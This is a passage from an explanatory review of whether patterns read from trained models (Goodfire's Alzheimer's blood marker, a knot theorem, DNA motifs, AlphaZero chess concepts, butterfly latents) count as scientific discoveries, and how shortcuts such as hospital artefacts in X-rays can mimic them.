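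Goodfire does not describe the tubes, waiting times, storage or extraction methods for either cohort. It says that OPTIMA differs from the Oxford study in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample collection and sequencing. These differences help the case for fragment length, since an accident in one laboratory would not normally recur in another cohort. But a common practice, such as recruiting patients through clinics and controls through advertisements, could affect both cohorts.

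The researchers write that fragment length may predict the disease "because it tracks real pathology, or because it correlates with confounders". The nine latents would have had high attribution scores in either case. The researchers also write that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism.

### How new was the marker?

Goodfire calls fragment patterns a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, but researchers had already measured fragment lengths in other diseases. Curtis and colleagues date the first report of altered fragment lengths in cancer to more than 25 years ago, and researchers have since used length in many cancer tests. Cui, Du and colleagues also studied a brain disease in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (2020), examining fragment lengths in 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people.

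Even the link with Alzheimer's disease had been reported before. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and others, whose title mentions differences in cell-free DNA fragmentation between patients and controls. The patients had a similar total amount of cell-free DNA but significantly less at two of the usual fragment-length peaks, around 166 and 500 base pairs. Goodfire's statement that no earlier work had tied the disease to fragment length is therefore wrong, though a short conference abstract is easy to miss.

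The earlier result is not settled either. Macías and colleagues, some of whom appear to have worked on the 2020 abstract, later measured fragment size in 35 patients and 35 controls. The median was 167 base pairs in patients and 165 in controls, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.451). A median over the whole sample can stay the same while lengths change in particular regions, so this doesn't contradict Goodfire's finding. But it does mean a doctor could not expect to recognise the disease from median fragment length alone.

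Goodfire's more modest claim, that nobody had systematically applied fragmentomics to Alzheimer's disease, is easier to defend. As late as March 2026, Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* that fragmentome analyses remained largely unexplored outside cancer. Detailed measurements in 354 regions also go well beyond a comparison of peaks.

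Attribution gave Goodfire's team a reason to try fragment length first. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", meaning that the model's features help researchers choose which of many possible signals to test. That description fits the evidence well. Researchers who knew the cancer literature could have calculated the same seven measurements without using Pleiades, and the final classifier runs without the model. But the team had expected something else, and the attribution scores changed what they tested.

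### Claims and confirmation

Goodfire's life sciences page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). The research post describes the work more cautiously, as an early proof of concept. A third Goodfire page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, adds the condition "if validated" and announces experimental validation and a publication.

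As of mid-2026, neither that publication nor results from the larger cohorts that Goodfire said it was studying seem to have appeared. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning listed a paper about the model, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*. The paper describes how well Pleiades performs on tasks such as finding regulatory elements in the genome, so its acceptance does not amount to peer review of the proposed marker.

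The trade magazine GEN, in *Prima Mente Unlocks Early-Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model*, repeated the claim of a novel class of biomarkers. It also reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with an 89% success rate, or 97% when combined with leading protein markers such as pTau-217. These figures are for the whole model and cover two diseases, so they don't show how well the 11 length measurements work or whether adding them would improve a protein test.

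The closest thing to independent support comes from cancer researchers. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, an undated entry in a European archive of genetic data, describes a study of 1,446 people. Its summary reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's disease in an analysis of 645 of them, but gives no measure of accuracy. Two of the study's other cohorts, with 570 and 231 people, are almost exactly the same sizes as cohorts in the paper by Annapragada and colleagues, so the two studies probably come from the same group.

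The published paper makes a weaker claim about the brain. Annapragada and colleagues examined 1,576 people and built a classifier for liver disease, using 423 people to develop it and 221 others to test it. They also saw changes in people with neurodegenerative conditions. However, a press release from Johns Hopkins Medicine (2026), *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals*, says there were too few cases to develop a classifier for each of these other diseases. Several of the researchers founded companies that work on such blood tests.

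These results make it more plausible that fragment patterns change in Alzheimer's disease. They do not replicate Goodfire's classifier, because none of the studies tested its 11 measurements. A larger test may come from SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. According to GEN, Prima Mente is already using Pleiades in that study. The test would be most informative if all the sites collected and stored blood from patients and controls in the same way.

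## Which patterns read from models have been confirmed outside them?

Goodfire's blood marker still needs to be tested on a larger group of people. In mathematics, genetics and chess, researchers have already checked patterns from trained networks by other means. Mathematicians proved a theorem, biologists edited the DNA of living cells, and grandmasters solved puzzles before and after studying a network's moves.

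None of these results came from attribution on internal features. The mathematicians and biologists used attribution, but only to find which inputs mattered. The chess researchers searched a network's activations without attribution. The table also includes a study of animal photographs that used SAEs.

| Subject | How researchers found the pattern | Outside check | Kind of find |
|---|---|---|---|
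| Knots | Attribution on inputs | Proof | New |
| Permutations | Attribution on inputs | Proof of one theorem | New |
| Proteins that bind DNA | Attribution on inputs | Genome editing at one site | New, partly confirmed |
| Chess | Directions in activations, no attribution | Puzzles for four grandmasters | Probably new uses of known ideas |
| Fish and butterflies | SAE latents, no attribution | Comparison with known traits | Rediscovery, plus one wrong label |

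### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is moved without being cut. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others measure the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds.

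A network trained to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric measurements was right 78% of the time on knots it had not seen, against 25% for guessing. It was never wrong by more than 2. This suggested that the signature was linked to the measurements, but did not show how.

To find out which measurements mattered, the team calculated a score for each:

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

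- xᵢ is one of the measurements, rescaled so that the scores are comparable.
- L is the loss.

This score leaves out the multiplication by (a − a₀), so it measures the network's sensitivity to a measurement rather than the measurement's contribution.

Three numbers stood out, and a new network given only those three was as accurate as the original. All three describe a tube around the knot. In the geometry the team studied, the tube's surface is flat, so one can cut it open and lay it out as a parallelogram. Its sides are the longitude, which runs once along the knot, and the meridian, which runs once around the tube.

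The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle. Imagine a walker who starts on the meridian and sets off at a right angle to it. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, she returns to her starting point after going once along the knot. Otherwise she has also drifted around the tube, and the natural slope counts those turns. The formula is

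slope = λ × a / (a² + b²)

- λ is the length of the longitude.
- a is the part of the meridian that points along the longitude.
- b is the part of the meridian at right angles to the longitude.

The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. For one knot with twelve crossings, λ is 27.72, a is −1.28 and b is 0.51, which gives a slope of −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the signature is −8. A straight-line formula using only the slope predicted signatures with 78% accuracy, so the slope alone accounted for everything the network had learned from the dozen measurements.

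### Counterexamples and a proof

Davies and colleagues then conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is never larger than

c₁ × volume + c₂

The volume is that of the space around the knot, which is finite in this geometry, and the constants c₁ and c₂ are the same for all knots. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, including one of about 1.7 million knots. But the team also built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids to try to disprove it, and some of them were counterexamples.

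Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain how the gap can grow. Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction and someone twists them together. Each full twist changes the slope by about 9 but twice the signature by only about 8. The gap therefore grows by about 1 per twist, and enough twists make it larger than any fixed multiple of the volume.

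The corrected theorem allows for this. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Most knots have the required geometry and are called hyperbolic. The injectivity radius r is roughly the size of the largest ball that fits around every point outside the tube without overlapping itself. It is small if the space has a narrow passage somewhere, but in practice it is seldom very small. Half the slope is therefore a good estimate of the signature unless the space around the knot is large or very narrow in places. The largest gap the team found would require c to be at least 0.234, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough for all knots.

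The proof divides the space around the knot into tetrahedra, whose number is at most a constant times volume / r³. The mathematicians use these pieces to build a surface that has the knot as its edge and meets the tube at almost exactly the natural slope. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives a knot's signature from any surface the knot bounds. This surface cannot be very complicated, so the signature cannot be far from half the slope.

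The result is a discovery because it was new to mathematicians and holds for knots that nobody has computed. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that the network plays no part in justifying the result. A mathematician can check the proof without knowing that anyone trained a network, so it doesn't matter that nobody fully understands how the network made its predictions.

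### Was the network necessary?

*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result machine learning had yet produced in the study of knots. Ernest Davis, in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), gives the network much less credit. He says it only showed that a link existed and picked out three measurements. People chose the dozen candidates, invented the natural slope, constructed the counterexamples and wrote the proof.

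Davis also thinks conventional statistics would probably have found the same three measurements. Neural networks are most useful when each example has very many inputs, such as pixels, and the answer depends on most of them in a complicated way. This dataset had nearly three million examples with only a dozen inputs each, and the relationship was a simple formula.

Davis's review does not include such a statistical analysis, but the proof paper makes the claim plausible. Davies and colleagues write that their experiments with the slope started from a plot of the signature against a, the part of the meridian that points along the longitude. Anyone with the right data could have drawn that plot. But KnotInfo, a published table of knot invariants, lists a without its sign for knots with up to 12 crossings. The slope has the same sign as a, so a mathematician who used that table could easily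 have missed the relationship.

Attribution may also have helped with the correction. The injectivity radius ranked among the next most important measurements, though Davis does not mention this. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the mathematicians noticed this ranking after the counterexamples had appeared. But they could also have arrived at the radius through the proof, where it limits the number of tetrahedra.

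Davis objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition" because the network only indicated which measurements seemed important, though he considers that help worthwhile. This use of a network is close to what Goodfire calls hypothesis triage.

### A pattern in permutations

The same *Nature* paper contains another mathematical result, about permutations (the different ways of ordering a list), and Davis accepts that the network was much more important there. For certain pairs of permutations, mathematicians can draw a graph called a Bruhat interval, in which the nodes are permutations and each link is a swap of two items. They can also calculate a short formula for the pair, the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. A conjecture that was then 40 years old says that the unlabelled graph determines the polynomial. Nobody knew how to calculate the polynomial from that graph, and the graphs can have more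 than 360,000 nodes, too many for a person to take in.

Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the unlabelled graph. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient. When they gave it only the part of the graph that earlier work had suggested, its accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99%.

They then calculated a gradient for every node, kept the top 1%, and looked up which swaps linked these nodes. Swaps involving the first or last item in the list were more common than expected. The pattern appeared again when the team retrained the network ten times. The network had never received the swaps' labels, and the mathematicians had not expected these swaps to matter.

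This led them to a way of splitting the graph into two parts. They proved that every graph has at least one such split from which one can calculate the polynomial, but finding it requires the labels. They also conjectured that every such split gives the right polynomial, which, if true, would settle the old conjecture. A computer check of about three million graphs, and of 130,000 larger ones, found no exception. That is encouraging, but the first knot conjecture had also passed large computer checks before the team found exceptions.

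### Motifs in DNA

Biologists cannot prove that a pattern holds in all cases, so they have to test it in cells. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied transcription factors, which are proteins that attach to DNA and help control when genes are active. Each prefers certain short DNA sequences, called motifs. Biologists knew many motifs but much less about how the distance between two motifs affects binding.

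Researchers measured where four proteins, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, attach to DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. They then trained a network, BPNet, to read 1,000 bases (letters of DNA) and predict how strongly each protein binds at each base. On chromosomes they had left out of training, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as repeating the experiment did.

To find motifs, the team clustered attributions:

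1. Score every base in about 148,000 stretches of DNA with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that traces a prediction back through the network to the inputs.
2. Cut out the short sequences with high scores.
3. Line up similar sequences and sort them into groups.
4. Average the scores in each group, position by position. The result is a motif.

Unlike SpRAy with pixel heatmaps, this procedure can group copies of a motif wherever they occur in the DNA, because step 3 lines them up first.

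The procedure found 51 patterns. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, pieces of DNA that have copied themselves to many places in the genome. Such copies can mislead a program that only counts frequent sequences, because their whole sequence is frequent, whether or not a protein binds to it. The averaged attributions highlighted only the short parts that helped BPNet predict binding. The team chose 11 representative motifs from the other 33 patterns. Several were already well known, which is some evidence that the method works.

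### Nanog and the turns of the helix

Around the Nanog motif, the attribution scores rose and fell about every 10.5 bases. The DNA helix makes one full turn every 10 to 11 bases, so sites 10.5 or 21 bases apart are on the same side of it. The scores suggest that Nanog binds better when other motifs that help it are on the same side of the helix.

According to Avsec and colleagues, nobody had noticed this pattern before. Counting bases would not have revealed some of those responsible for it, because they were no more common than others around the Nanog motif, even though they contributed strongly where they occurred.

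Five networks trained on different parts of the data all produced the pattern, so it was not peculiar to one network. The distances between Nanog motifs in the genome also tended to be multiples of about 10.5 bases, and the measured binding of Nanog was stronger at those distances. The spacing and binding checks still depend partly on the model, because the team had used BPNet's attributions to decide which sequences counted as motifs.

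Better support comes from *MEPP*, which used a different method and type of binding data. It analysed more than three million DNA sequences around possible Nanog sites and found that the positions of helpful Sox2 motifs repeat about every 10 bases. The data again came from mouse embryonic stem cells, so this doesn't show whether the pattern holds in other cells or species.

### What the edited cells confirmed

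BPNet also predicted that a nearby Sox2 motif strengthens the binding of Nanog, but that a nearby Nanog motif does not strengthen the binding of Sox2. Avsec and colleagues obtained this prediction by inserting pairs of motifs into random DNA sequences on the computer and running BPNet on them.

They tested this in living cells by using CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA, to change two bases in either the Sox2 motif or the Nanog motif in one region that contains both. They used three separately produced cell lines for each change.

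| Edited motif | Effect on Sox2 binding | Effect on Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the edit and reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif and reduced nearby |

BPNet had predicted all of these effects. This is strong evidence that Sox2 helps Nanog in this region and that Nanog does not help Sox2. It is much weaker evidence for the 10.5-base pattern, because the team damaged the motifs but did not move them. A more direct test would be to insert five bases between the motifs, which turns one of them to the opposite side of the helix, and then about ten, which brings it back. If the pattern is real, Nanog binding should fall with five bases and recover with ten. The paper's abstract mentions the spacing and the one-way cooperation together just before reporting the CRISPR validation, so readers may think that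 CRISPR validated both.

Later researchers have also used BPNet to examine ideas they already had. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* compares a network trained on normal white blood cells with one trained on cells that lack the protein MORC3. The researchers suspected that MORC3 closes off stretches of DNA that contain many copies of a motif. When they inserted up to 35 copies into DNA sequences on the computer, only the network for normal cells predicted that large clusters would be less accessible, which supports their idea.

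### Chess concepts without attribution

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown with probes that its network contains many concepts chess players already use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that players did not have.

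They decided against the usual attribution methods because some of AlphaZero's inputs are yes-or-no values, for which they consider gradients unsuitable. They also wanted to take into account both the network and the search through possible continuations, which AlphaZero combines to choose its moves.

Instead, they compared good and bad continuations of the same position. The search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several inferior ones. For each sequence, the team recorded the network's activations after every move. A program then looked for a direction that met two conditions:

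- The activations point further in this direction along the preferred sequence than along the inferior ones, at every move compared. For ideas that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the comparison is reversed.
- The sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries is as small as possible, so that most entries are zero.

Suppose the activations have only three entries. They are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and then (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) along the preferred sequence, and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) and then (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) along an inferior one. The direction (1, 0, 0) meets the first condition with a single non-zero entry, because the first number is higher in the preferred sequence both times, while neither of the other two is.

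A direction found in this way may represent something trivial or well known, so the team filtered the candidates. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. This favoured ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the test positions for the concept. The earlier version trained on some example positions and was tested on others. It learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

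The last filter was for novelty. The team collected the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and tried to rebuild each concept's direction from each set:

novelty = error when rebuilding from human games − error when rebuilding from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this number stayed positive no matter how many building blocks they allowed. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. If both percentages apply to the same set of candidates, about 17 of every 1,000 survived.

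The novelty score compares two collections of games and doesn't measure what people know. Grandmasters might understand an idea that rarely occurs in their games, perhaps because their opponents prevent it.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, took part in the final test. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

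| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error appears to be too small. Given the published totals and the number of concepts that showed a gain, no change or a loss, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, instead of 7 times. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it rules out chance much less firmly than the reported figures would.

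The test also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for complicated and unnatural moves, but consider this less likely for such experienced players, who search for hidden ideas all the time. A comparison with random positions, like the one used for the pupil network, would have helped show whether the particular concepts mattered.

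One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn advance, and then retreated it to that same square. The pawn advance left the opponent's king less protected, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised the grandmaster. On new puzzles for the same concept, the grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

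Schut and colleagues could describe the chess concepts only roughly. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, argue that a scientific discovery requires people both to understand how a model works and to connect this with existing knowledge in their field. The natural slope meets this standard because mathematicians can define it and use it in further theorems. The chess concepts meet it only in part, since grandmasters apparently learned to use some of them, but nobody can yet say exactly what the examples of one concept have in common.

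### Catalogues of latents

SAEs can produce thousands of latents from a scientific model much faster than researchers can test what those latents represent outside it. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) suggested that SAEs could help researchers discover unknown patterns in many sciences, from ecology to genomics and weather. They tested the method by checking whether it could find things people already knew.

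In a later version of their study, Beattie and colleagues ran DINOv3, a vision model that learned from unlabeled images, on 56,300 photographs of fish and trained an SAE on its activations. They gave the SAE no information about anatomy, then compared its latents with body parts that people had marked in other photographs. For seven of the ten body parts, at least one latent matched reasonably well. Parts that took up less of the images were harder to find, which is a problem for discovery because people are more likely to have overlooked small or rare features.

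The butterfly test is closer to a real search. Two species of *Heliconius* butterflies have evolved to look almost the same, and biologists needed decades to work out the small differences in their wings. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from 24,800 butterfly images and gave each latent a score for how well it separated the two species:

selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

A latent's selectivity is 1 if it separates the species perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing. For example, an AUROC of 0.9 gives a selectivity of 0.8. The score uses only the latent's activation and the species name, not attribution, so it cannot show whether a network relied on the latent to recognise a butterfly.

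The team examined the five highest-scoring latents for each of three pairs of lookalike butterfly subspecies. A co-author who is an expert on these butterflies judged whether each latent matched a difference biologists already knew. The top latent for each pair did. These three latents responded to the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing's rays, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. Depending on the pair, 60% to 100% of the top five latents matched known differences.

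All of these differences were already known. The results show that a researcher who did not know them could have found them quickly, though the expert who recognised them did know what to look for. The team also noticed that one image near the top of a ranking had the wrong species label. Correcting such errors is useful but does not add to biologists' knowledge of butterflies.

Some of the top-ranked latents did not match a known difference. They could represent wing markings that biologists have missed, or differences in how people photographed the two species. Somebody would have to examine more butterflies, preferably from other collections, to find out.

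Similar work exists for other kinds of data. Beattie and colleagues cite Donhauser and others, who extracted biological concepts from a model of microscope images in 2024. Beattie and colleagues now describe searching for unknown biological patterns in their own study as future work, to be done with specialists.

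## Why can a shortcut look like a discovery?

The butterfly latents that matched no known difference might respond to new wing markings or to the way people took the photographs. Even perfectly accurate attribution could not show which, because a network can use an unnoticed artefact in the same way as a new biological sign. Either one would predict the label and surprise the researchers, and ablating it would change the output. Researchers need to know how the data were produced to tell the two apart.

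### One network, two possible worlds

Suppose the lung scans come from two hospitals, 1,000 from each. Hospital A treats many serious cases, so 80% of its patients are ill. Its scanner produces the unnamed texture on 90% of scans. At hospital B, 20% of patients are ill and 10% of scans show the texture. Within each hospital, texture and illness are unrelated.

| | Scans with the texture | Of these, ill | Scans without it | Of these, ill |
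|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 720 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Hospital B | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| Together | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 260 (26%) |

In the pooled data, patients whose scans show the texture are almost three times as likely to be ill, but only because the texture indicates which hospital the scan came from. At hospital A, 80% of patients are ill whether or not their scans show the texture, so a doctor there learns nothing from seeing it.

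If the network has no better way to recognise the hospital, it will learn to use the texture. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of illness divided by the chance of health. On that scale, 74% is +1.05 and 26% is −1.05, so the texture contributes about 2.1. Ablating the texture would confirm this figure, and the attribution would be correct.

Suppose instead that half the patients at each hospital are ill and that the texture is a real sign of disease, found in 74% of ill patients and 26% of healthy ones. The pooled data would again contain 1,000 scans with the texture, 740 of them from ill patients, and 1,000 without it, 260 of them from ill patients. If the scans are otherwise alike, the same training produces the same network, with the same attribution of 2.1, so no analysis of the network's features could show which of the two situations it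 came from.

Checking accuracy at each hospital separately may not reveal the shortcut. In the first situation, a network that answers "ill" whenever it detects the texture is right on about 74% of scans at both hospitals, so its performance looks stable. But calling every patient at hospital A ill would be right 80% of the time, and the network's AUROC within either hospital is 0.5, no better than chance.

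The rule "ill if the texture is present" is easy to follow, but that doesn't make it a discovery either, because it contains no medical knowledge. Gambhir and colleagues treat the ease of computing or approximating a model as separate from its scientific content.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such networks had learned. In the usual training data, the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

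The team recreated this situation with 112,120 negative images from one American hospital and 408 images from an online collection, whose positive cases came from scientific publications and websites. They also assembled a seemingly better dataset, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues report that both sets of networks had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from their training sources. When the team tested each set on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 for one and 0.70 for the other.

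The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The original Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs, while X-rays in publications probably show clear signs of disease. That difference could have caused the gap without a shortcut. Simpler models had the same gap.

To see what the networks used, the team applied Expected Gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. These letters looked different in the two sources. When the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image, the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01,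 or from about one in a million to about even. Only about 4 in 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

The maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues consider these likely confounders because radiologists don't routinely check them for COVID-19. That reason is weak on its own, since a real discovery would also be somewhere radiologists don't look. The drop in performance on outside data is much better evidence of a shortcut. It shows that the networks relied on something that didn't hold in the outside data, but it doesn't show that the heart or diaphragm was responsible.

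Some shortcuts work in more than one dataset. In the Spanish data, the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the positive images but only about 5% of the negative ones. Networks could recognise the beam's direction and the patient's sex in both datasets. If hospitals everywhere use the front-to-back view mainly for their sickest patients, a network could pass repeated outside tests without detecting any sign of disease in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

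Later work suggests that the choice of data made a large difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut. They found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Such classifiers can only find shortcuts that people have already thought of, so the three datasets may still contain others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from one year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and gives shortcuts as a major reason.

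### Race in medical images

A pattern can also hold up well on data from other institutions and still have no explanation. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell this from an X-ray. On chest X-rays from institutions that had not supplied training data, the networks' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

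The team treats race as a social category rather than a biological one, so they looked for physical or medical differences that might stand in for it. None came close to the images themselves:

| Information used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from other institutions | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 at most |
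| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The networks could still predict race when all their images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. The information was not confined to one region of the X-ray, since one ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole. The prediction worked even after the team had filtered out everything but the finest detail and its radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Heatmaps were little help. Covering the regions they highlighted lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher.

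One result fits this account less well. When the team trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUROC was only 0.75. Balancing may have left fewer training images, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the diseases themselves.

A later study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, suggests instead that its networks inferred race from known confounders. The networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. This explanation may be right for ultrasound but not for the X-rays, where the obvious confounders predicted race poorly. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

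The X-ray pattern was new to radiologists and holds at several institutions, so it meets most of the criteria for a discovery. But nobody knows what it reflects. It could be differences in bodies, in people's lives and medical care, or in how American hospitals take images. Attribution on internal features might show whether a network combines many weak cues or relies on one strong feature. Someone would still have to identify what the images that activate that feature most strongly have in common, and experts can't see the pattern in these X-rays.

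### Models trained without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that models trained without labels such as diagnoses can also learn shortcuts, which can affect every classifier later built on them. This matters for discovery because researchers often search for patterns in such models, including Pleiades and the vision model behind the butterfly study.

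They started with PubMedCLIP, a medical model that learned by matching images with text, and trained a COVID-19 classifier on its activations. The X-rays came from the same American hospital and online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every hospital image correctly but mislabelled 40% of the negative images in the online collection as COVID-19.

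To find out why, the team used BiLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that explains why a model represents two images as similar. It splits the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. For example, if the score is 0.8, the method might assign 0.6 to writing in both images and 0.2 to the lungs. In the PubMedCLIP examples, the model represented two COVID-positive X-rays as similar because both had text-like annotations. The analysis didn't need diagnoses or the images' sources, so it could have revealed the problem before anyone trained the classifier.

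General image models had similar weaknesses. CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the team put the logo on every picture in a test of truck types, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the people in photographs of fish rather than the fish. On a balanced set of photographs that all contained people, accuracy at naming the fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins.

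Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these preferences largely to the training methods. Writing and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise different crops of a photograph as the same picture, and they can do that by detecting a person in the middle. A feature for people is useful in many tasks, so it is not a fault in itself. But an SAE trained on such a model can only recover information the model has kept. A biologist who used one to look for unknown markings on fish might mostly find features that respond to anglers.

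Even a very simple method can have this problem. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector of manufacturing defects that compares each product photograph with photographs of flawless products. Attribution showed that part of its score came from fine detail in the background. When the team resized the images with a better method that smooths out such detail, the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. The team presents its study as the first to show that shortcuts are widespread in learning without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector it examined was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

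### "The model, not the world"

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object more generally to searching trained models for discoveries. They write that "interpretability research is about interpreting the model, not the world". Ordinary training rewards a model for good predictions, however it arrives at them. If the model has not learned the mechanisms that produced the data, even a perfect tool cannot extract them.

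Their evidence comes from three fields:

- **Proteins.** SAEs trained on models of protein sequences have found latents for known biological structures, such as the sites where other molecules bind.
- **Cells.** Geneformer and scGPT are models of gene activity in single cells. An analysis of their attention patterns found that they reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Another study found that such models were no better than simpler methods at predicting the effect of a disturbance to the cell.
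- **Planets.** Models trained on orbits predicted the paths of planets accurately, but probes found that they had not learned Newton's mechanics.

The gene example has the same structure as the two hospitals. If gene Z switches on both X and Y, then X and Y are active together, so a model can use one to predict the other. But switching off X in a living cell would leave Y unchanged.

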